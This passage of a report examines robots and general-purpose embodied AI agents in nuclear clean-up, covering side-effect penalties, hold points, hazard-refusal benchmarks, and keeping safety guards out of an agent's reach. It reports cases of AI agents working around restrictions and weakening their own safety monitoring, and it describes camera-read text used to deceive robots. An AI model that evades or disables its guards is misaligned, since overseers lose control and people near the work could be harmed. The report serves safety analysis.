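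Krakovna and colleagues point out a similar weakness. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, and the crash would spill any coffee in the car. A robot that compares its actions with inaction therefore has no reason to avoid spilling the coffee. Amodei and colleagues add that stopping suddenly is not really passive when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

Inaction is a poor baseline for real waste too, because it can lead to very different outcomes, some of them unsafe. On 4 December 2026, New Mexico ordered the Department of Energy to remove 2,600 drums of radioactive waste from Los Alamos by the end of 2031. ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026) reports that the drums are deteriorating and that wildfires threaten the area. Federal officials have said that the drums are protected. If the drums stay where they are, the result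 could be anything from a few more rusty drums to a fire that spreads their contents.

There are several replies to this problem.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by breaking a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works when the task needs only a small permanent change. It can fail in clean-up, where the necessary change can be much larger than the side effect. Suppose a tank will stay sound for many years, so that d is 0 if the robot does nothing and 0.75 if it cements the tank. A careful method earns a reward of 9. A quick one earns 10 but damages a pipe support, which adds 0.05 to d. The robot will prefer the careful method to the quick one only if β is more than 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). But it will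 prefer the careful method to doing nothing only if β is less than 12 (9 ÷ 0.75), so no value of β makes it choose the careful method.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the designer give more weight to states that people value. A state with sludge in the ground could then be given zero weight. This solves the problem for the states the designer thinks of, but part of the measure's appeal was that the designer didn't have to think of every state.

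The designer can choose auxiliary goals related to the robot's work, as Turner and colleagues suggest. For clean-up, these might be keeping the way out clear, keeping the containment intact and being able to reach each valve. A puncture would affect at least one of these goals, while cementing the sludge would not affect any of them much. But this list closely resembles the safety functions in a safety case, so the licensee has to do the safety-case analysis first.

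Amodei and colleagues suggest using a policy known to be safe, though not the best, as the baseline instead of inaction. A nuclear site often has one, because people already have an approved procedure for the work. If the robot compares its results with those of the procedure, the cement counts as 0 and the damaged pipe support still counts as 0.05. Any β above 20 then gives the right choice.

The last reply seems the most promising, but it needs a working procedure and a good prediction of what that procedure would leave behind. It also doesn't help with damage the robot can't foresee. If a pipe is missing from the robot's model of the room, the robot predicts no effect from cutting through it, so there is no penalty. On a site with poor records, this may limit the approach more than the choice of formula does.

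### How engineers protect against permanent mistakes

Engineers were dealing with permanent mistakes long before anyone wrote these formulas, and their methods solve some of the same problems.

A hold point is a step in a procedure where work stops until a named person has checked it and agreed to continue. Before a robot pours cement into a drum, someone might have to compare the contents with a laboratory result. A hold point works like a very large penalty on the permanent step, except that the person can remove it. The person also knows which changes the job requires, so they can allow those and prevent other damage. The check can also bring in a new measurement while a mistake is still easy to correct.

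But the check has to test for the right fault. At the sites that send waste to WIPP, a contractor reviews and certifies the containers on the department's behalf, so the drum that burst had presumably passed a check. A radiation reading couldn't have shown that its contents would react, so someone would have had to ask about the chemistry.

A mock-up is a full-size copy of the workplace, without the radioactive material, where the team can rehearse. Like the robot's predictions in the formulas, it shows what an action would lead to before anyone takes it. It can also reveal problems missing from the computer model, such as a cable that catches on a bracket. A mistake on a mock-up wastes only some scrap metal and an afternoon. But engineers build the mock-up from the same records as the computer model, so a pipe missing from those records will be missing from both. Teams may also skip rehearsing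 steps that seem too ordinary to practise, as TEPCO did with the pipes at Fukushima.

Retrievable storage means keeping waste where people can get it back, with good records and enough space to lift out a single package. It is the closest of these methods to relative reachability because earlier states can still be restored. If someone discovers a robot's sorting mistake ten years later, workers can still open the right container. French law requires the country's planned deep repository to stay reversible for at least a century. WIPP's designers wanted the waste to become irretrievable in the long run, and expected the salt to move and entomb it.

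If waste is kept retrievable, someone has to guard and maintain the store, and anything that can reach the waste can also damage it. The drums at Los Alamos, which have been easy to retrieve for decades, were in tents above ground when a wildfire came within miles of them in 2011. A formula that only counts open options would rank the tents above the repository. A licensee has to compare the value of being able to correct a mistake with the yearly risk of leaving the waste accessible. Being able to correct a mistake becomes less valuable as checks on the waste improve.

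Planned recovery means deciding, before the robot goes in, how to get it out. The plan might include a line to pull it back, a second robot, or wheels that turn freely when the power fails. In attainable utility preservation, leaving the room would be an auxiliary goal. Planned recovery adds equipment that works even if the software has failed.

A recovery can cause new damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes "side harms", the new harms that a recovery causes, among its criteria for judging how well a software agent repairs a mistake. A winch that drags a robot across a contaminated floor can raise dust or pull down a pipe, so the plan should also specify when to abandon the recovery and where to leave the robot so that it doesn't block the next one. TEPCO had to make that choice during the job in 2015, with a crawler that was still working.

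### Should reversibility decide what a person approves?

A supervisor can't study every action of a busy robot, so a licensee has to choose which ones need approval. Ranking the actions by reversibility is an attractive way to do it:

1. A supervisor can check only a limited number of actions carefully.
2. If a mistake is reversible, someone can correct it afterwards.
3. If a mistake is irreversible, a person can only help beforehand.
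4. So the supervisor should approve the irreversible actions and leave the rest to the robot.

The rules for an AI model in *SIGMA* (2026) support this kind of caution. Under them, the model should accept a worse expected result in exchange for less risk of irreversible harm, because people can usually return to a missed opportunity later. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible in every later step. If a robot cuts through a support at the start of a job, it may have to work around a sagging tank until the job is done. This is a good reason to put approvals early in a sequence.

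The second premise fails when a mistake does harm before anyone corrects it. A robot can open a ventilation damper and close it a minute later, but a worker may have breathed in dust in between. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and say that reversibility shouldn't replace a judgement of how serious the harm could be. The ranking can also waste the supervisor's time, because every cut into scrap metal is permanent but most of them don't matter.

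A series of actions can also be hard to undo even when each action alone is easy to undo. A robot could move ten drums, each of which it could easily move back, and leave the last one blocking the robot's way to the others. An approval rule applied to one action at a time would not detect this.

People may also disagree about how to rank actions by reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can undo. One of them then reviewed a sample with an AI's help. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original class, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The review wasn't independent, because a co-author did it and approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches. Still, some of the disagreements were about questions that a nuclear site would also face, such as who can carry out the recovery and whether a possible failure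 should count.

They also replayed recorded runs of software agents to see how often different rules would have required approval. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have required it 1,904 times and a simple rule that separated reading from writing 1,895 times, so ranking by reversibility didn't reduce the supervisor's work. In 29 other runs, an attack had succeeded and they could trace the harmful action. Their rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. When they treated those visits as ordinary reading, their rule's total fell to 18.

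In another of their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's change but also erased a colleague's later work. A robot that returns a valve to its old position could do similar harm if a worker has since connected a hose to the pipe. A reversible action can therefore stop being reversible once someone else relies on its result.

The strongest objection for clean-up is that refusing an action can also have irreversible effects. If a supervisor delays emptying a leaking tank, nobody can put back the liquid that leaks out in the meantime. The *SIGMA* rules say only that people can "usually" return to a missed opportunity, and old waste is one of the exceptions. An approval screen should therefore show the likely harm from waiting as well as the damage the action could do.

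These objections are good reasons not to use reversibility alone, but the case for checking permanent actions beforehand still stands. A licensee could combine reversibility with the seriousness of the harm:

| | Little harm if it goes wrong | Serious harm if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People can restore the earlier state | The robot acts, and staff check a sample | An automatic guard limits the action, because the harm may come too quickly for a person |
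| People can't restore it | A person approves a whole batch, such as all cuts inside a marked area | A person approves each action at a hold point, after a new measurement |

This puts most of the supervisor's time into the bottom right-hand corner, where it is most useful. The licensee still has to decide how to classify an action when nobody knows what is in the pipe. Waghmare and Sufi put any action their software doesn't recognise in the most cautious class. Under the same rule, nearly every cut in a building with poor records would go to the supervisor. The licensee can reduce that number by having the robot photograph and measure the pipes first, which changes very little in the room.

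## Whether the same reasoning works for general-purpose AI agents with bodies

Hold points and approval screens work best when somebody has listed the robot's actions in advance. Making such a list is realistic for a robot that maps a pond, sorts debris or cuts along a line that a person has chosen. It is much harder for an embodied agent, an AI system that plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with a physical body.

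Embodied agents use one or both of two kinds of model. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, such as a plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and produces movements. Robots that run on these models differ from the machines regulators have considered so far in several ways:

- People give them instructions in ordinary language. Someone tells the robot to "clear the bench", and the software works out which objects that covers.
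- They make open-ended plans. Nobody writes down the order of the steps beforehand.
- One model does many tasks, from folding laundry to opening a fridge.
- Developers replace the model often.

ONR's second sandbox project, with its single-task components, didn't cover a robot like this.

### From camera image to movement

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, released a VLA called π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how it works. Suppose that someone tells the robot to clean a kitchen:

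1. Up to four cameras film the scene: one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. The model receives several recent frames from each, a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A second model picks the next short step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can do this instead.
3. A third model can draw pictures of what the cameras should show if the step goes well. It draws new ones when the step changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't.
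4. The software adds labels for how to do the job, such as a speed, a quality score of 5 out of 5 and "mistake: false". The developers trained π0.7 on failed attempts as well as good ones, and the labels steer it towards the good ones.
5. The VLA turns all this into 50 movement commands. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes.
6. A simple conventional controller moves the joints to follow the commands. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of the robots, and then switches to a new set.

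π0.7 matched specialised models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it followed instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in its training data. But none of the six steps includes a written rule about what the robot mustn't touch.

A supervisor could at least read the text from step 2 and look at the pictures from step 3. However, the pictures show where a movement should end but not the path it will take. There would also be about 900 sets of them an hour, and the supervisor in the earlier sorting example struggled to give proper thought to 120 decisions an hour.

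Instructions in ordinary language also give less control than they seem to. If robots always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the model will often repeat it even when told to do something else. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking for rubbish to be put in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin. π0.7 did much better than earlier versions, but the problem is serious for clean-up, where the unusual instruction might be to leave one particular bottle alone.

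Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, has a separate planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes this planner as a vision-language model that follows the video, chooses the next step and calls a vision-language-action (VLA) model to carry it out, just as it can call a search engine. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), developers can adapt a smaller VLA to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This quick adaptation wouldn't reduce the work of the safety case to the same degree, because a new body has a different reach, weight and grip.

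### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test with 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. The danger is sometimes clear from the words and sometimes only from the image. None of the tasks can be finished safely, so the robot should refuse.

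The team tested twelve vision-language models, which controlled an arm through simple commands such as "pick" and "place", and eight VLAs. Each vision-language model received 273 hazardous instructions, three for each scene. Separately, the team asked it whether carrying out each instruction would be risky. Some of the results were:

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
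|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| π0.5 (a VLA), as released | not asked | 0% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 after extra training | not asked | 0% | 34.6% |

Ten of the twelve vision-language models recognised more than 87% of the dangers when asked, but only two refused more than 70% of the time when they controlled the arm. A licensee therefore can't tell how a robot will behave by asking its model about safety.

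A low harm rate isn't good evidence either. The Qwen model did little harm because it failed 94% of the tasks. π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, can't refuse in words, and its training contained no refusals. When the team trained it further on harmless tasks with similar objects, it became more capable and its harm rate nearly doubled.

The team used an AI to sort the 1,224 episodes in which vision-language models caused harm, based on the short notes each model wrote after acting, and people checked a sample. In about half of the episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its notes. That share was only 15 to 17% when the victim was a baby or a kitten, but 70% when nothing living was at risk. This is discouraging for clean-up, because an empty cell has nobody in it to hurt but also lacks the cue that seems to have drawn the models' attention to danger.

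The models did worst at tasks that resemble misconsignment. In these tasks, the robot was told to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. Moving a closed bottle looks harmless, and the models refused only 6.7% of the time and caused harm 61.1% of the time. A waste cell may well contain a lot of closed bottles too.

A reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut the harm rate across the twelve models from 37.4% to 30.4%. A licensee could write similar reminders about sealed sources and pressurised cans, but these reminders would cover only hazards that someone had anticipated.

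The test's simulator has no fire or breakage, so "harm" means that the robot produced a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Every hazard was visible from the start, and 88% of the refusals came before the arm moved. The test therefore can't show whether an agent would stop halfway through a job if it uncovered something unexpected, as clean-up robots often need to do.

There is much less evidence from physical robot arms. In a discussion of deliberate interference, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and Zhang in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical arm. The model completed the harmful outcome in all five tasks, each tried once. If every trial had the same independent chance of ending in harm, that chance was probably at least 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. But the five tasks weren't a random sample of ordinary work, so the result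 doesn't show how often a normal job would go wrong.

The same survey describes an attack that places deceptive text where a robot's camera will capture it. Old sites are full of signs and labels, some decades out of date, so a robot that treats writing as an instruction could cause problems there even without an attacker.

Models seem to be improving. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents in a 2024 test refused only 5 to 10% of hazardous household instructions. In a 2025 test with 1,350 hazardous tasks, even models that were good at perceiving hazards almost never refused. The best models in the November 2026 test refused 72%, but the tests are too different to show how much models have improved.

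Most of these tests still take place in simulated homes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) comes a little closer to a decommissioning cell because its 13 hazard categories include changes in lighting and blocked views. No published test seems to use a nuclear cell. *CAPSafe* (2026), another new test, warns that its scores don't certify that an agent is ready for use.

### A narrow task and a fixed model

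The safety of the robots in earlier sections rests largely on five conditions:

1. The robot has a narrow task.
2. Its model stays the same.
3. It works in an enclosed space.
4. It can't affect the guard that limits the harm.
5. Engineers know a safe state in which to leave it.

If the licensee uses a general-purpose agent as its developers intended, the agent does not meet the condition that its task be narrow. An agent with 20 basic skills can combine them into about 10 trillion ten-step sequences (20¹⁰), far too many for engineers to check. Adelard points out that, without a way to tell whether a plan is correct, a monitor can only react once the system has entered an unsafe state. For example, an alarm may sound only after the robot has punctured a tank and liquid has spilled.

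The licensee can restore much of this condition by accepting only a short list of approved instructions and by limiting the robot's body, for example by leaving off a cutting tool so that it can't cut the wrong pipe. The physical limits are more useful because the list controls what people ask for but not how the robot does it.

These limits remove some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested eight VLAs and also reports a tension between how widely they generalise and how safely they act. If a robot will only do five approved jobs, a specialised machine may be easier to justify.

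A fixed model is easier to restore. Physical Intelligence announced π0 in October 2024, π0.5 in April 2025, π*0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026, about one every six months. In the earlier waste-sorting example, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 took 150,000 items, or more than seven months of work, so a licensee that always switched to the newest model would replace each one before it finished testing it.

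A clean-up site can refuse the updates, but it has to freeze every part of the system that affects the robot's movements. For π0.7, that includes the models that choose the steps and generate the pictures, and the labels for speed and quality. Changing the speed label alone could make the arm hit things harder.

Where the model runs also matters. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its models through a service that runs them on remote computers. A licensee using such a service would need a guarantee that the model version won't change and permission to send data off the site. A model can instead run on the robot itself, like the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), but that model is available only to selected testers.

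Freezing the model also has a drawback. If someone finds a dangerous fault in it, the licensee has to stop using the robot, add protection against the fault, or retrain the model and repeat much of the testing. Customers of the new service can also train the models on their own data. The rise in π0.5's harm rate is a good reason not to rely on a supplier's safety results after such training.

### An enclosed space

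The safety argument based on the enclosure applies best to general-purpose agents. A concrete wall that can withstand the robot's hardest blow will do so whatever the agent plans, provided the agent can't open the door. A glovebox gives weaker assurance because a strong arm can break the window, so the licensee has to limit the arm's force or strengthen the box.

Adelard has doubts about full autonomy, but not for a robot that works in an enclosed space and can't cause a hazard there. In clean-up, the second condition is harder to meet. A sealed room with loose scrap and drained pipes might qualify, but not if it also held a full tank that the robot was strong enough to damage. The exception therefore covers some decommissioning jobs, but not every job in a thick-walled cell.

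Waste also has to leave the enclosure eventually, and a wall doesn't protect anyone from a wrong label. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades failures partly by how easy they are to detect. It gives an undetectable failure with a minor effect on safety the same medium rating as a failure with a significant effect that a monitor or supervisor would catch. A plausible but wrong label is hard to detect, so the separate radiation check on outgoing containers is as necessary for a general-purpose agent as for a simple sorting robot.

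### A guard out of the robot's reach

Two disclosures in October 2026 bear on the fourth condition. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

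These were software agents, and much of what happened doesn't apply to robots. A software agent and its monitor may run on connected computers, so an agent with enough access can change the monitor's settings, but a robot can't reprogram a relay. Software agents can also try many ways around a restriction in a few minutes, while a robot arm needs seconds for every movement. And the agents in Anthropic's cases had internet access, which a robot in a sealed cell can work without.

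The disclosures therefore can't be used to estimate how often a robot would interfere with its guard, but they do make it unwise to base a safety case on the assumption that the agent will leave the guard alone.

An agent with a body could physically interfere with the guard by pushing a box in front of a scanner, pulling out a cable or bending a whisker away from the wall. It could do this unintentionally, since an agent that has to clear a bench might treat the guard's sensor as clutter. Physical damage such as a punctured tank also can't be reversed from a backup, as a changed setting often can.

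The licensee can restore the fourth condition with fairly ordinary engineering:

- Put the guard's electronics outside the cell, and its sensors where the arm can't reach them.
- Make the guard cut the power if anyone or anything disconnects a sensor.
- Require a person to turn a key outside the cell to reset it.
- Give the planner no command that can change the guard.

Hansen and Xu explain that Google's planner can call any function that developers define for it. A function that resets the emergency stop after a false alarm would be convenient, but it would also give the agent control over that safeguard.

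Some of the newest safety features rely on the agent itself. Hansen and Xu report that Google's planner halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby. This is useful, but a fault in the planner could also disable the protection against that fault. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* described this feature in earlier models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends using separate software to check each action against limits on force and position, and adding an independent emergency stop.

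*EMBGuard* (2026) proposes a middle option, a separate AI model that checks each action against the scene before the robot takes it. With 2 or 4 billion parameters, the model performed about as well as much larger commercial models from 2025. It might catch hazards that no simple device can detect, such as a bottle in the wrong place. But it is also a learned component, so the licensee would need evidence of how often it fails, especially in scenes where the agent also fails.

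### Somewhere safe to stop

Open-ended plans don't meet the condition of a known safe state, because whether a robot can stop safely depends on what it is doing. An agent that chooses its own steps can choose one that is dangerous to interrupt. For example, it might hold a leaking valve shut with one arm while reaching for a clamp with the other. Cutting the power would then restart the leak.

The agent may also misjudge how much of a task it has finished. In Google's tests, the planner had to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from just started to nearly finished, and it was right 57.4% of the time. This was better than its competitors and far better than guessing, but too low for deciding whether a half-finished job is safe to leave. It was better at finding when something happened, such as a cup becoming full, with an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of 0.96 seconds.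 An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 24 centimetres in that time.

Losing the connection to the model raises a similar problem. A robot running π0.7 can have up to a second of commands left when the link fails. The licensee has to decide whether the robot should finish them, which might complete a grip, or stop at once, which might drop the object.

The licensee can restore the condition for a limited set of jobs. It could allow only tasks in which the robot can stop at any moment without causing harm, such as taking photographs or moving light scrap across a floor. For other tasks, conventional software could reject any plan that doesn't include a safe way to stop at each step. That software would need a reliable test for safety, so this works only for steps that engineers have analysed. The agent could then choose the order of those steps but not invent new ones.

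### The case for starting in clean-up

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for or against using general-purpose agents early at nuclear sites. The strongest case for it might go like this:

1. In a home or factory, the worst thing a capable robot is likely to do is injure someone nearby.
2. A sealed cell has nobody in it, and its walls already contain radiation and dust.
3. The work varies too much for fixed programs, and skilled remote operators are scarce.
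4. So a cell is one of the places where a capable agent would do the least harm and the most good.

The third premise is strong. A robot that must handle whatever is in an old canister needs general abilities more than a robot on an assembly line does. It may encounter some objects only once, so it would make little sense to build and test a specialised system for each.

Clean-up sites also have advantages that homes lack. They have mock-ups, shielded cells, and operators who could take over the arm when the agent gets stuck. The licensee must write a safety case, which a regulator examines. Delay also carries risk when a building is leaking. Adelard's route map mentions that a risk assessment could combine the safety benefit of doing a project with the risk of not doing it.

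Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says that people can redirect the robot in everyday language, which makes it "ideal for instructing robots through volatile, hazardous environments". But the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tell users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including anywhere that a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a hazardous building can contain jobs in which a malfunction would cause no such harm, but a licensee would have to show that its job was one of them.

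### The case for learning somewhere else

Opponents can accept that cells have strong walls, but they would object that the first premise covers only injuries, when the worst outcome in a cell may be a breached container or a batch of wrongly packed waste. The walls limit how far the harm spreads, but the most dangerous material is inside with the robot.

A new technology also improves partly through its mistakes. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 actions and its developers need ten examples to correct the fault, they have to let it take about 10,000 actions and cause ten accidents. In a warehouse that might mean ten broken boxes, but in a cell it could mean ten spills, some of them permanent, and perhaps a robot that nobody can retrieve.

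Cells are also poor places to collect evidence. Few objects are alike, cameras degrade, and nobody can walk in afterwards to see what happened. Some errors would be discovered only years later, when somebody opened a container. Developers could learn faster in a mock-up, where they can set up dangerous situations and repeat them. On this view, an agent should finish learning and have its model frozen before it enters a cell.

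Many supporters of early use could agree to that, which narrows the dispute. Both sides would probably also accept Adelard's suggestion that early adopters start with systems that have no safety role. This would allow an agent to tidy loose scrap in an empty cell but not to work next to a full tank.

### The facts in dispute

The two sides still disagree about several facts, and the answers may differ from one building to the next:

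- How much harm the robot could do inside the enclosure. This depends on its strength, its tools and what is in the cell. Supporters tend to picture scrap metal, and opponents a tank of liquid.
- How many of the agent's mistakes somebody would catch before they became permanent. A dropped can is obvious on camera, while a can in the wrong container may not be.
- How well a mock-up predicts behaviour in the real cell. If it predicts well, the agent can make nearly all its mistakes on harmless copies. If it doesn't, some of the learning has to happen in the cell, whatever anyone intended.
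- How much better the agent is than a person with a remote control. The published results for π0.7 come from tasks such as laundry and espresso, and there seem to be none for sorting or cutting radioactive waste.
- How quickly the building is getting worse. Two years of practice elsewhere cost little if the waste is in a sound store, but more if it is in a leaking silo.

The first of these probably matters most. If the robot can't do serious harm in the cell, the agent may as well learn on the job. If it can, even a large advantage over remote operation might not justify the risk, because the licensee has no reliable figure for how often the agent would make a serious mistake.
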